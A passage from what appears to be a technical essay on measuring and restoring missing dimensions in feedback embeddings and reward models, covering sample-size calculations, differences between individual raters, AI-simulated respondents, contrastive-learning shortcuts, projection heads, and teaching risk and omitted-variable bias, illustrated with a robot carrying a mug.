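For minimal pairs, the calculation is simple. Suppose researchers already have a direction for tilt and want to know whether new pairs follow it more often than chance. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, they need roughly:

| Share of pairs that point the right way | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 80% | 18 |
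| 70% | 40 |
| 60% | 160 |
| 55% | 620 |

If the shift due to tilt is a quarter of the standard deviation of the random differences along that direction, about 60% of pairs will point the right way. The pairs have to be independent, so 160 recordings of the same path at the same desk would not work.

Finding the direction requires additional pairs. If the shift is a tenth as long as the random difference within a typical pair, and the randomness is spread evenly over many dimensions, the average difference across 100 pairs has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. With 400 pairs, the cosine rises to 0.89. The eight mug motions illustrate the problem but are far too few to detect a weak dimension in a real embedding.

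Comparing a trained embedding with an untrained one calls for a different test. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) recommend running a pilot study, then estimating how much more data the comparison needs. They use McNemar's test, which is based only on the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, among 200 held-out motions, 30 are classified correctly only with the trained embedding and 15 only with the untrained one. The statistic is (30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5.0, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. With 100 motions and the same proportions, it would be 2.5, too low to detect the difference.

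Nobody has to rate the angle of a mug, since a program can calculate it. Raters are necessary for dimensions such as how alarming a motion looks, and their disagreements hide weak effects. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k raters is kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. With r = 0.2, one rater gives 0.2, five give 0.56 and sixteen give 0.8. Suppose a probe's predictions would correlate at 0.3 with perfectly reliable ratings. The noise lowers this to 0.13 with one rater, 0.22 with five and 0.27 with sixteen, and the study needs the following numbers for the same 80% probability:

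| Raters per motion | Motions needed | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 342 |
| 5 | 123 | 615 |
| 16 | 85 | 1,360 |

If new motions are quick to produce, as they are in a simulator, collecting many motions with one or two ratings each is more efficient. On a real robot, where each recording takes time, using more raters per motion makes better sense. Either way, the ratings should come from many different people, because one person's idea of an alarming motion may differ from everyone else's.

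## What if people judge on different dimensions?

Averaging over many raters cancels out their random errors, but it can also hide a dimension on which they disagree. If half of the raters like formal answers from an AI assistant and half dislike them, formality has no effect on the average verdict, although every rater judges on it. A researcher who relied on the average would leave formality off the list of dimensions to test.

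### How averaging hides a dimension

Suppose 100 people each choose between a formal and a casual version of the same answer. Fifty of them like formality and choose the formal version 90% of the time. The other fifty choose it 10% of the time. On average, the formal version gets 45 + 5 = 50 votes, the same as if nobody cared about formality and everyone chose at random.

The two cases look different once each person has judged several pairs. With ten pairs per person, 99% of people in the divided group would choose the same style at least seven times, compared with 34% of people who toss a coin.

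AI companies often train assistants on people's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its standard preference model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A common extension gives each annotator k a number βₖ for how consistently they choose:

Pr(k chooses A) = σ(βₖ[r(A) − r(B)])

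The reward r is still the same for everyone. Positive values of βₖ can change how random each annotator's choices are, but they can't make one annotator prefer the formal answer and another the casual one.

Similarity judgments avoid this problem. People who like formality and people who dislike it can both see that a formal answer differs from a casual one, so formality stays in the average dissimilarity matrix. But that average can mislead in another way. Suppose one person notices only speed when comparing the mug motions, and another notices only distance from the laptop. The average of their squared dissimilarities fits a two-dimensional map perfectly, even though each person uses only one dimension. According to *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, MDS will probably fit averaged judgments well whatever the individual judgments look like.

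### Three forms of difference

People who judge the same behaviors can differ in three ways:

- **Reweighting:** everyone prefers the same end of each dimension, but some people care more about it. All users may want accurate and polite answers, while one puts accuracy first and another politeness.
- **Reversal:** people prefer opposite ends of a dimension, as with formality.
- **Item-specific reactions:** someone dislikes one particular answer for a reason that no shared dimension captures, such as a bad memory of the town it mentions.

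A single embedding can serve people who weight the same dimensions by different amounts or in opposite directions, provided that each person gets their own reward weights. It can't predict reactions that are specific to individual items, because knowing how someone reacted to one item doesn't help predict their reaction to the next. INDSCAL, a scaling method with shared dimensions, lets people differ only in how heavily they weight each dimension.

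### Higashi's four models

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested which of these forms best describes real raters. The study reanalyzed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 raters judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. It also included a small set of odor ratings.

Each item has a list of eight numbers, f, which is the same for everyone. A neural network turns a few of a person's judgments into four numbers that describe the person, and a second network turns those into the person's weights, w. The predicted rating is w · f + b, where b is a constant. Four versions of the model give people increasing freedom to differ:

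| Model | What can differ between people |
|---|---|
| D0 | nothing |
| D1 | the size of each weight, but not its sign |
| D2 | the size and sign of each weight |
| D3 | the same as D2, plus a separate offset for every item |

Each model includes the one before it, so the level at which predictions stop improving indicates how people differ. Higashi tested the models on people who were not in the training data, using some of each person's judgments to predict the rest.

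| Items and task | Raters | Judgments used per person | Gain of D1 over D0 | Gain of D2 over D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, arranged by personality | 1,682 | about 34 arrangements | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Faces, rated for attractiveness | 2,501 | 20 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Faces, odd one out | 504 | 20 | +0.061 | −0.009 |
| Artworks | 551 | 100 | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| Photographs (EVA dataset) | 175 | 100 | +0.017 | +0.020 |
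| Photographs (AADB dataset) | 55 | 100 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Jokes | 10,849 | 20 | +0.039 | +0.004 |

The gains are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual judgments, or in the share of correct predictions for the odd-one-out task. For artworks, the correlation rose from 0.432 to 0.554 with D1 and 0.575 with D2. When raters liked two items about equally on average, the average rating predicted which one a given person preferred no better than guessing, but D1 predicted it correctly 57% of the time for faces and 62% for artworks. For odors, personal weights brought no detectable gain.

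Reweighting was enough for faces. Two other face datasets showed a small advantage for D2. But in one of them, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and no one's weights were, on the whole, opposed to the population's. In the attractiveness data from the table, this was true of only 1.6% of raters' weights.

D2's small advantage elsewhere doesn't rule out reversals, because D1 can imitate them. If D1 learns "abstract" and "figurative" as two separate dimensions, it can give one person a large weight on the first and another a large weight on the second without changing any signs. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly from that rater's ratings.

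For artworks, the weights varied most along a direction from abstract to figurative, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population. They weren't a separate group, since the weights formed a single hump centered only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a bell curve centered there would put 27% of people on the other side of zero. Only 9.6% of raters had weights that pointed against the population's overall, because the rest of the 28% agreed with it enough in other respects.

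The size of this group also depends on who is rating. When 129 people, mostly students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, 3.1% had weights that pointed against the overall weights of their population, compared with 9.6% in the original data. D2's advantage over D1 was 0.007. Reducing the original data to a similar size did not remove the difference between the samples. Among the 129 people, having reversed preferences on art did not predict having them on fashion or landscapes, although those who agreed closely with the majority in one domain were somewhat more likely to do so in the others.

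The study provides less evidence about item-specific reactions because Higashi trained D3 only on faces. For the attractiveness of new faces, D3's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.203, compared with 0.441 for D1. This is expected, since an offset learned for one face doesn't help predict ratings of another.

### From artworks to behavior

The items in this study were faces, art, photographs, jokes and odors, so applying its results to robot motions or an assistant's answers is an inference. Higashi formulated the four models after analyzing the first dataset, and the interpretation of the art results was also post hoc.

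Judgments of AI-written text show some evidence of reweighting. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators chose between pairs of texts, and a separate regression for each annotator estimated how much each dimension influenced the choice. Two relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while another two gave high weights to several dimensions. Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices in the Community Alignment dataset better when they learned separate weights for each annotator. A minority of annotators in that dataset preferred paragraphs to bullet points, which suggests that reversals occur too.

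For robots, how people's judgments differ probably depends on the dimension. Few people want their coffee spilled, so users are likely to differ only in how much a tilted mug bothers them. But they could easily disagree about whether speed is good or bad, because one user might find a fast arm efficient and another alarming.

### Testing one person at a time

The standard noise ceiling measures how well people agree with one another, so lasting differences between people count as noise. In the earlier three-rater example, the embedding without tilt correlated at just 0.07 with Carla's judgments. Researchers can find out why by having her judge the same motions twice. If her two sets of judgments correlate at ρ and their errors are independent, a perfect model of Carla would correlate at √ρ with either set.

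If ρ is 0.64, her ceiling is 0.80, and a score of 0.07 means the embedding lacks something she consistently judges on. If ρ is 0.01, her ceiling is 0.10, and no model could do much better than 0.07.

Without the square root, the ceiling would be too low. In Higashi's data on arranged faces, D1's predictions correlated with people's remaining judgments at 0.338, higher than the 0.309 correlation between two halves of a person's own earlier judgments. This is possible because both halves contain the person's random errors, while the model's predictions also draw on what it learned from other people.

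Using other people's data also explains how 10 to 20 judgments per person could be enough in this study. Even so, D1 needed 100 ratings per person to improve significantly on the population model for photographs. For artworks, D2's advantage over D1 almost doubled between 20 and 100 ratings. Estimating each art rater's weights directly took far more data, a median of 383 ratings per person.

Existing datasets may have too few choices from each person to show whether people judge on different dimensions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a median of 225 pairs per person from Community Alignment but only 15 from PRISM, so a failure to find personal differences in PRISM could reflect too little data. Adding raters doesn't solve the problem if each one judges an item only once. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels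 for hateful and offensive posts, notes that when three annotators split two to one, the dissenter may have a different standard or may have misread the post.

Minimal pairs need fewer judgments because they isolate one dimension. Given 20 pairs that differ only in formality, a person who prefers one style 90% of the time has a 99% chance of choosing it at least 15 times. Someone who chooses at random has a 4% chance of choosing one style or the other at least 15 times.

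### Reporting results for groups

It makes sense to report an embedding's scores separately for different groups of people, but grouping them by age or sex may miss the differences that matter. Higashi's four numbers per person accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract art, but barely predicted a person's age, sex or interest in art. Researchers can instead group people by their judgments of half the behaviors, then score the embedding for each group on the other half. They should still report where the raters came from, because the two samples of art raters gave very different results.

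Another check is whether a model reproduces which people judge similarly to each other. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, used eight people's arrangements of the same 100 images. They started with DreamSim, an image embedding trained on many people's similarity judgments. For each person, they learned a weight for each of the embedding's 1,792 numbers to match that person's arrangement. They then used the original and personal versions to tune models that predict brain activity.

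Tuning with the original version brought the brain models closer to individuals' similarity judgments, but the models still did not reproduce which participants judged alike. Tuning with the personal versions improved both. The result is tentative because there were only eight participants, but it illustrates how a model can score better on average and still fail to capture the differences between people.

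### Can AI models stand in for raters?

Collecting hundreds of judgments per person is expensive. One alternative is to simulate the raters, which Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested in *Answering the persona, not the person* with 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. They described each person to two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 attributes such as country, age and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

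To measure how many independent patterns the answers contained, they calculated the participation ratio from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the 15 questions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio would be 15 if the answers to all 15 questions were unrelated, and 1 if they all rose and fell together. For the map of the mug motions, whose eigenvalues were 2, 2 and 1, the same formula gives 25/9, or about 2.8. The ratio is 2 without tilt, and including tilt brings it to just below 3 because tilt counts for less than a full dimension.

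The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for respondents simulated by Gemini and 5.31 for those simulated by GPT-5-mini, so the simulated ratios were only 52% and 55% of the human one. Random errors in people's answers may explain part of the gap, because they weaken the correlations between questions and so raise the ratio. If every question had a reliability of 0.7 and the errors were independent, correcting the correlations would lower the human ratio to about 7.1, which is still well above both simulated ratios.

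They were also poor at imitating particular people. Their answers correlated with the matched person's at 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.44 for a regression that predicted people's answers from the same 31 attributes. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't restore the missing variety, because the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the attributes left unexplained.

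Other results look more favorable. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes "digital twins", AI models that each simulate one person based on that person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Suchecki and Florès also cite a study of 57 product surveys in which simulated consumers ranked products by purchase intent almost as reliably as people did.

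But a simulation can score well by giving typical answers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins given detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic data and 0.629 for random guessing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models performed better in some respects but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

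Most of this evidence concerns surveys and behavioral experiments, but Contreras studied judgments of AI behavior by comparing people's ratings of 300 assistant answers with AI judges' ratings. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, even though the sample was chosen to have a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. People and AI judges agreed considerably more on each assistant's average score. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with simulated participants based on GPT-4o, an older model. It found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people accurately.

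AI judges may be adequate for estimating how guarded an assistant seems on average. They are much less suitable for discovering that people disagree about formality, because simulated raters tend not to reproduce the differences between individuals.

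## Why do feedback embeddings lose dimensions?

When tests show that an embedding doesn't capture tilt, the cause can lie at any stage of the system. The camera may be too coarse to show the tilt, the robot may never have tilted the mug, or users may not have commented on it. If the recordings and comments both contain tilt, training may not reward the encoders for representing it, or their last layer may shrink it to almost nothing. Researchers need to find the stage responsible before trying to fix the problem, since more comments about tilt won't help if the camera can't show it. It makes sense to check the stages in the order data pass through them.

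### The input and the behaviors

Some criticism of a story depends on more text than the 512 tokens CARP's encoder accepts. Matiana and colleagues recommend using "Show, don't tell" sparingly as a test phrase because it often requires information from the rest of the story. The team also replaced characters' names with generic ones when cleaning the data, so CARP probably can't match a story to the complaint that a name doesn't suit the setting.

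Yang and colleagues' robot encoder receives camera images and readings of the arm's state, but no sound. If a user dislikes the whine of the motors, the encoder can represent it only through something correlated with it, such as speed. The team also shrank the images, in one simulator from 640 × 480 pixels to 224 × 224. If a mug's rim spans 40 pixels in the original image and tilts by 3 degrees, one side is two pixels lower than the other. After shrinking, it is only one pixel lower.

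To check whether the input contains enough information to judge a dimension, researchers can show people what the encoder receives, such as a shortened passage or a small, silent video. If people can judge the dimension from the original but not from this version, the input lacks the information they need. People can't interpret joint readings, so training a model directly on labeled examples of the dimension works better for those. If the model succeeds, the information is in the input. A failure is less conclusive because the model may need more examples.

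The next possibility is that the behaviors never varied on the dimension. In both of Yang and colleagues' simulators, the gripper always points straight down, so the encoder could not have learned about gripper orientation from any comment. Their real arm could turn its gripper, but the team collected the arm's 321 trajectories to vary in the three features that the comments covered. Researchers can check for this problem before training by calculating how much each candidate dimension varies, both within pairs and across the dataset, and how strongly it correlates with the others.

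### What critics leave out

When people describe something, they leave out much of what they see. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to ordinary rules of conversation, such as saying no more than the listener needs. Someone describing a photo will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" unless the positions matter. The team estimates that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, express a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

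They tested five CLIP models trained on these captions by having them choose the right caption out of four. On spatial relations, the models scored 26% to 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On captions with "not", they scored 12% to 13%, because they tended to ignore the word and pick a caption that mentioned something the picture did show. Across 32 models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs, more data and larger models improved counting, barely helped with negation, and did not help with spatial relations or with "before" and "after".

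The team then asked people to caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. The table shows how many captions per 100 contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from COCO, an older caption dataset | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| from PixMo, which asks for counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| from Kamath and colleagues, who ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

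The COCO figure for "before" and "after" is a poor baseline, since COCO's instructions tell people not to describe the past or future. But PixMo's figure is just as low, and negation shows the same pattern. Kamath and colleagues point out that people could evidently put these concepts into words. Longer captions did not have the same effect, because people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

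The same comparison can show why users don't mention tilt. If they mention it when asked how the robot held the mug, they probably thought it too obvious or unimportant to say. If they still don't, it may be hard to describe. To test this, researchers can show each comment to a second person and ask which of two motions it refers to. If users consistently choose the level mug but the second person can't identify it from their comments, users are responding to the tilt without describing it clearly. Users may also leave out a criticism because it is awkward to make, such as telling a friend that their story is dull. In that case, anonymous comments should mention the dimension more often than signed ones. These checks extend a result about captions to criticism, where people may leave out different things.

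Image captions offer some indirect evidence about awkward subjects. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how often captions in a smaller version of LAION mention 146 visual concepts. The average was 2.16% for a color and 1.63% for an object, but 0.0003% for a stereotype. Politeness may be part of the reason, but the count doesn't adjust for how often each concept applies to a picture. Two CLIP models also recognized animals and objects better than emotions or the traits people infer from faces, both of which captions seldom mention. The rarely mentioned concepts may be harder to see, so this comparison doesn't show that the lack of mentions caused the difference.

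The story data probably omits strengths more than faults. A sentiment classifier labeled only 32% of CARP's critiques as positive, and the negative ones were twice as long on average. Readers may therefore enjoy a quality but write few detailed comments about it. Having a model write the comments, as in LAGEA, doesn't avoid the problem, because Kamath and colleagues found similar omissions in GPT-4's writing.

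### What contrastive training is guaranteed to keep

Omissions matter because of how contrastive training works. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved which information it recovers from pairs of different kinds of data, such as images and captions. They assume that hidden factors of three kinds generate each pair:

- content c, which has the same value in both items
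- style s, which affects both items but can change at random from one to the other
- factors m₁ and m₂, each of which affects only one of the items

The two items are x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂), where s̃ is the altered style. Speed and distance would be content if every comment on the mug motions reported them correctly. If nobody mentioned tilt, it would affect only the trajectory, and a user's choice of words would affect only the comment.

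The proof uses a simplified version of the contrastive loss, which the usual loss resembles when batches are very large:

E|g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)| − ½[H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))]

Here g₁ and g₂ are the encoders, E is the average over pairs, and H is entropy, which rises as the embeddings spread more evenly over the space. Encoders that minimize this loss satisfy g₁(x₁) = h₁(c) and g₂(x₂) = h₂(c), where h₁ and h₂ are invertible functions. The embedding therefore contains all the content and nothing else, although it may mix speed and distance in any way that can be undone.

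If g₁ varied with tilt, g₂ could not match it, because the comment carries no information about tilt. Matching pairs would end up farther apart, which would raise the first term of the loss. If g₁ ignored speed, the embeddings would spread less evenly over the space, which would lower the entropy and raise the loss.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

1. Content is identical in the two items of every pair.
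2. Every style factor has some chance of changing.
3. The functions f₁ and f₂ are smooth and invertible, so each item fully determines its factors.
4. The factors are continuous, and all combinations of their values can occur.
5. The embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors.
6. The encoders are flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, with unlimited data.

Real feedback violates most of the theorem's assumptions. "Move faster" doesn't specify a motion's exact speed or give any information about its distance from the laptop, and CARP uses 2,048 numbers regardless of how many content factors there are. The theorem therefore can't prove that a real embedding lacks tilt. It does show that, even under ideal conditions, nothing in contrastive training rewards keeping a dimension that people weigh but never mention.

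Daunhawer and colleagues also tested less ideal conditions, using computer-generated images of objects with written descriptions. The descriptions always gave the object's shape and position but never its rotation, the background color or the position of the spotlight. The trained embeddings captured shape and position well and mostly discarded the other three, even when the embedding was large enough to hold them. The object's color, which the descriptions gave only approximately, was also encoded when there was enough room. A large embedding may likewise encode a dimension that critics mention only occasionally.

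Cai and colleagues extended the theory to captions that omit or misreport something. Under their assumptions, the best encoders depend only on the factors that captions report reliably, and more data of the same kind doesn't change this. In a test on photos of objects, they wrote captions that mentioned between one and five properties. Probes on the image embeddings predicted the mentioned properties well and the others poorly. Replacing a property in the caption with a random value 90% of the time had about the same effect as leaving it out, so confused comments about tilt could be as unhelpful as having no comments about it.

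A property that captions omit can still be predictable if it correlates with one they mention. In simulations with ten variables, probes recovered almost nothing about the omitted ones when the variables were independent, but partly recovered them when the variables were correlated. A probe for tilt can likewise succeed by detecting speed if the two are correlated.

Researchers can test for this cause by training two embeddings on the same behaviors, one with all the existing comments and one with added comments that describe tilt accurately. If a probe tested on motions where tilt and speed are independent finds tilt only in the second embedding, the first lost tilt because it lacked those comments. Adding comments may not be the only solution. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves a similar result for more than two kinds of data,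 showing that the factors shared by any subset of them can be recovered. If people's choices served as a third kind of data, tilt could in principle be a factor shared by trajectories and choices, even if no one mentioned it.

### Shortcuts

A dimension can also disappear even when critics mention it, if the encoders can match comments to behaviors without it. Suppose critiques of stories mention both topic and pace, as in "the storm scene drags" or "the wedding is gripping". Each passage and critique has an embedding with two parts, one for topic and one for pace. The topic similarity of two items is 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. Their pace similarity is 1 if both are slow or both are gripping, and −1 otherwise. Their total similarity is a weighted average of the two.

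The table gives the average contrastive loss with t = 5 for three batches:

| Batch | Topic only | Half topic, half pace | Pace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| four topics, two passages slow and two gripping | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| two topics, each with a slow and a gripping passage | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| one topic, with a slow and a gripping passage | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

In the first batch, topic alone identifies the right critique, and giving pace half the weight raises the loss. The best weight for pace is about 7%, but it lowers the loss only from 0.020 to 0.019, so training puts almost no pressure on the encoders to learn pace. In the second batch, every passage has a competitor on the same topic, called a hard negative, so the encoders need both topic and pace. In the third batch, every competitor is a hard negative, which is too many because topic no longer helps and the lowest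 loss comes from ignoring it.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved a more general result in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). If the features of the data are independent and evenly spread, then for any one feature there is an encoder that discards it and another that preserves it, and both reach the lowest possible loss as the number of competitors grows without limit. A low loss therefore can't show that an embedding has kept a particular dimension.

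They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent color better but shape and texture worse. With harder negatives, encoders represented shape and texture better but color worse, much as in the third batch. The team avoided this trade-off by training encoders on a combination of the ordinary loss and a harder version, which lowers the similarity of each matching pair by a fixed amount and raises that of the mismatched ones. All three features then improved. These experiments matched images with altered copies of themselves, so applying the results to critiques is an inference.

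CARP's training data, which has about 17 critiques per story, could allow such a shortcut. If batches of 2,048 were random and every story had the same number of critiques, only about one pair in 40 would share a batch with another from its own story. Most competitors would come from other stories, often with a different subject. Masking names and long quotations removed the easiest clues, but a critique that mentions a dragon would still be easy to match to its story.

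Topic alone probably wasn't enough, however, because many critiques, such as "this drags", don't mention a topic. The largest model's loss on held-out pairs was also still 4.51, compared with 6.9 for guessing among 1,000 critiques, so topic had not solved the task as it did in the first invented batch. Learning other dimensions would therefore have lowered CARP's loss, but the loss doesn't show which ones it learned. A direct test would have CARP and human readers match critiques with passages from the same story. If CARP's accuracy fell much more than theirs, it would probably be relying on topic.

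Yang and colleagues' loss has no competing comments in a batch, so this shortcut can't arise. They also gave each pair of trajectories a comment about every feature on their list, so ignoring any listed feature raises the loss. But if fast motions in the training data tended to be high, the encoder could partly use height to match "move faster". Minimal pairs for speed and height would reveal this.

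### "The pretrained encoder already contains it"

These gaps may matter little for large pretrained text encoders. RoBERTa and T5, for example, learned from huge amounts of text on many subjects, so they presumably represent humor and politeness before training on feedback begins. This applies less to the robot's trajectory encoder, which Yang and colleagues trained on only 359 trajectories in one simulator and 260 in the other.

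A dimension that the pretrained model represents may still not reach the shared space. CARP sums RoBERTa's output over all tokens and passes the result through a final layer, called a projection, that produces the 2,048 numbers. Suppose an encoder represents speed, distance and tilt equally, with coordinates of ±1. A projection that multiplies tilt by 0.2 weakens it, and one that multiplies it by 0 removes it. Either can happen even if the projection produces more numbers than it receives.

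The loss can be large in image models. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) describes a network trained to match altered copies of an image, including rotated copies. Using the network's output before the projection, a probe identified which of four rotations had been applied to an image with 67.6% accuracy. After the projection, accuracy was 25.6%, about the same as guessing. This is an extreme case, because the training rewarded the network for ignoring rotation. But a comment that never mentions tilt creates a similar pressure, because encoding tilt in the trajectory's embedding can't improve its match with the comment.

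According to *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023), the layer before the projection is more useful for classifying images than the projection's output, even when the projection is linear. Researchers who train image models therefore usually discard the projection after training. A feedback embedding needs the projection, however, because comments and behaviors can be compared only in the shared space.

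Embeddings can also lose dimensions through later projections. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) added a projection to CLIP that keeps the directions useful for recognizing objects and removes others. The projection helped with classification but made it harder to recognize the time of day in street scenes.

Matching can also be poor when the projection has kept the relevant information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, studied scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colors swapped only 58% of the time. Yet probes on its final embeddings identified which color belonged to which object with 96% accuracy for images and 100% for text, compared with 12% for guessing. Both the image and text embeddings contained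 the information, but along different directions. When the researchers trained a linear map to realign the text embeddings, leaving CLIP unchanged, matching accuracy rose to 95%.

The probe scores warrant some caution, because probes still reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text on encoders trained to ignore which color went with which object. The success of the linear map is stronger evidence. It also means the objection is partly right, because a dimension that seems missing when comments are matched with behaviors may still be in the embedding.

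Researchers can check whether the projection removed tilt by running the same probe before and after it. If tilt is readable only before the projection, the cause could be training or simply the reduction to so few numbers. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes a suitable control for image models, which replaces the learned projection with 20 random ones of the same size and averages the results. If tilt survives the random projections much better than the learned one, training removed it. If tilt survives the learned projection but the embedding of "keep the mug level" doesn't point toward those of level motions, the comment and motion embeddings are misaligned, and a linear map trained on comments about tilt should improve the match on new motions.

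## What happens when a dimension is missing, and can it be restored?

A missing dimension matters only if people care about it and a program acts on the embedding. If users don't mind a tilted mug, an embedding without tilt works as well as a complete one. If they care about tilt more than anything else, a robot can follow its reward model perfectly and still carry a tilted mug past the laptop. The more weight users give to tilt, the more they can lose.

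### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, introduced a measure of this potential loss. They consider a teacher who knows every feature that matters and a learner, such as a robot, that has only some of them. The teacher values a behavior at w · x, where x lists its true features and w their weights, scaled so that w has length 1. The learner receives Ax instead of x, where the matrix A may drop features, mix them or change their scale. The teaching risk is

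ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1

Each v is a change in the true features that leaves the learner's numbers unchanged. The risk is the most value that such a change of length 1 can add, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

In the mug example, suppose the features are slowness, distance from the laptop and levelness, each −1 or +1, and a person weights them 0.48, 0.36 and 0.8. If the embedding has lost levelness, only changes in levelness leave the learner's numbers the same, so the risk is 0.8. If it had lost distance instead, the risk would be 0.36. For someone whose weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, losing levelness carries no risk.

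The same embedding could score 0.92 on overall similarity, because that score depends on how people judge likeness, not on what they prefer.

The bound on lost performance follows from the definition. Let x_T be the average features of the teacher's behavior and x_L those of the learner's. Suppose the learner imitates the teacher so well that Ax_T = Ax_L. The difference δ = x_T − x_L then satisfies Aδ = 0, so dividing δ by its length gives one of the v's in the definition. It follows that

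|w · x_T − w · x_L| = |w · δ| ≤ ρ|δ|

The mug can go from level to tilted, a change of 2, so the loss can reach 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Values run from −1.64 for the worst motion to 1.64 for the best, so a robot that imitates speed and distance perfectly can still lose almost half of that range.

Imitation is rarely perfect. If the learner's numbers differ from the teacher's by less than ε, Haug and colleagues prove that the loss is less than

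ε/σ + ρD

where D is the largest distance between the true features of any two behaviors. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a direction perpendicular to the missing ones. The first term covers faint dimensions. If the embedding represents levelness at ±0.2, nothing is missing and ρ is 0, but σ is 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in the embedding could mean a loss of up to 0.5.

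Better demonstrations don't solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, five cells in a row have rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher demonstrates the best behavior, going to the right end, the learner can't distinguish this from going to the left end. The teacher gets a better worst-case result by moving back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor, because the behavior the learner could confuse this with is less harmful.

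The team tested the measure on 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, each with its own random reward. The learner received between 1 and 100 random mixtures of the block features and imitated the teacher's best policy (a rule for choosing actions). The learner's performance varied less as the risk fell, but it was often good even at fairly high risk, so the bound is pessimistic.

To calculate the risk, researchers need the person's weights and a complete list of features, which they don't have when they suspect something is missing. They can still calculate it for a candidate dimension after estimating its weight from people's choices between minimal pairs.

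### Credit for the wrong dimension

A reward model without levelness may also misjudge the dimensions it does have. Write s for slowness, d for distance and l for levelness, so that the person's value is 0.48s + 0.36d + 0.8l. Suppose that levelness rises by 0.5 per unit of slowness in the training data, which is the case if 75% of the slow motions and 25% of the fast ones are level. Distance is unrelated to both. Then l = 0.5s + r, where the remainder r is unrelated to s and d, and substituting this gives

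value = (0.48 + 0.8 × 0.5)s + 0.36d + 0.8r = 0.88s + 0.36d + 0.8r

A linear reward model fitted to the person's ratings by least squares therefore gives slowness a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.48. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward 0.48.

Suppose the robot has performed motion 6 (fast, far, tilted) and can either slow down or level the mug. The reward model predicts a gain of 1.76 from slowing down and none from leveling, so the robot slows down and leaves the mug tilted. The person would have gained more from leveling (1.6) than from slowing down (0.96).

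An ordinary accuracy test does little to reveal that a dimension is missing. On pairs of different motions drawn from the same kind of data, the model predicts the person's choice 86% of the time. On the 28 pairs formed by the eight mug motions, where levelness and slowness are independent, its accuracy is 75%.

The correlation can also reverse a preference. If 90% of the fast motions and 10% of the slow ones were level, levelness would fall by 0.8 per unit of slowness. The fitted weight on slowness would then be 0.48 − 0.64 = −0.16, and the robot would speed up for a person who prefers it to move slowly.

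### Optimizing an incomplete reward

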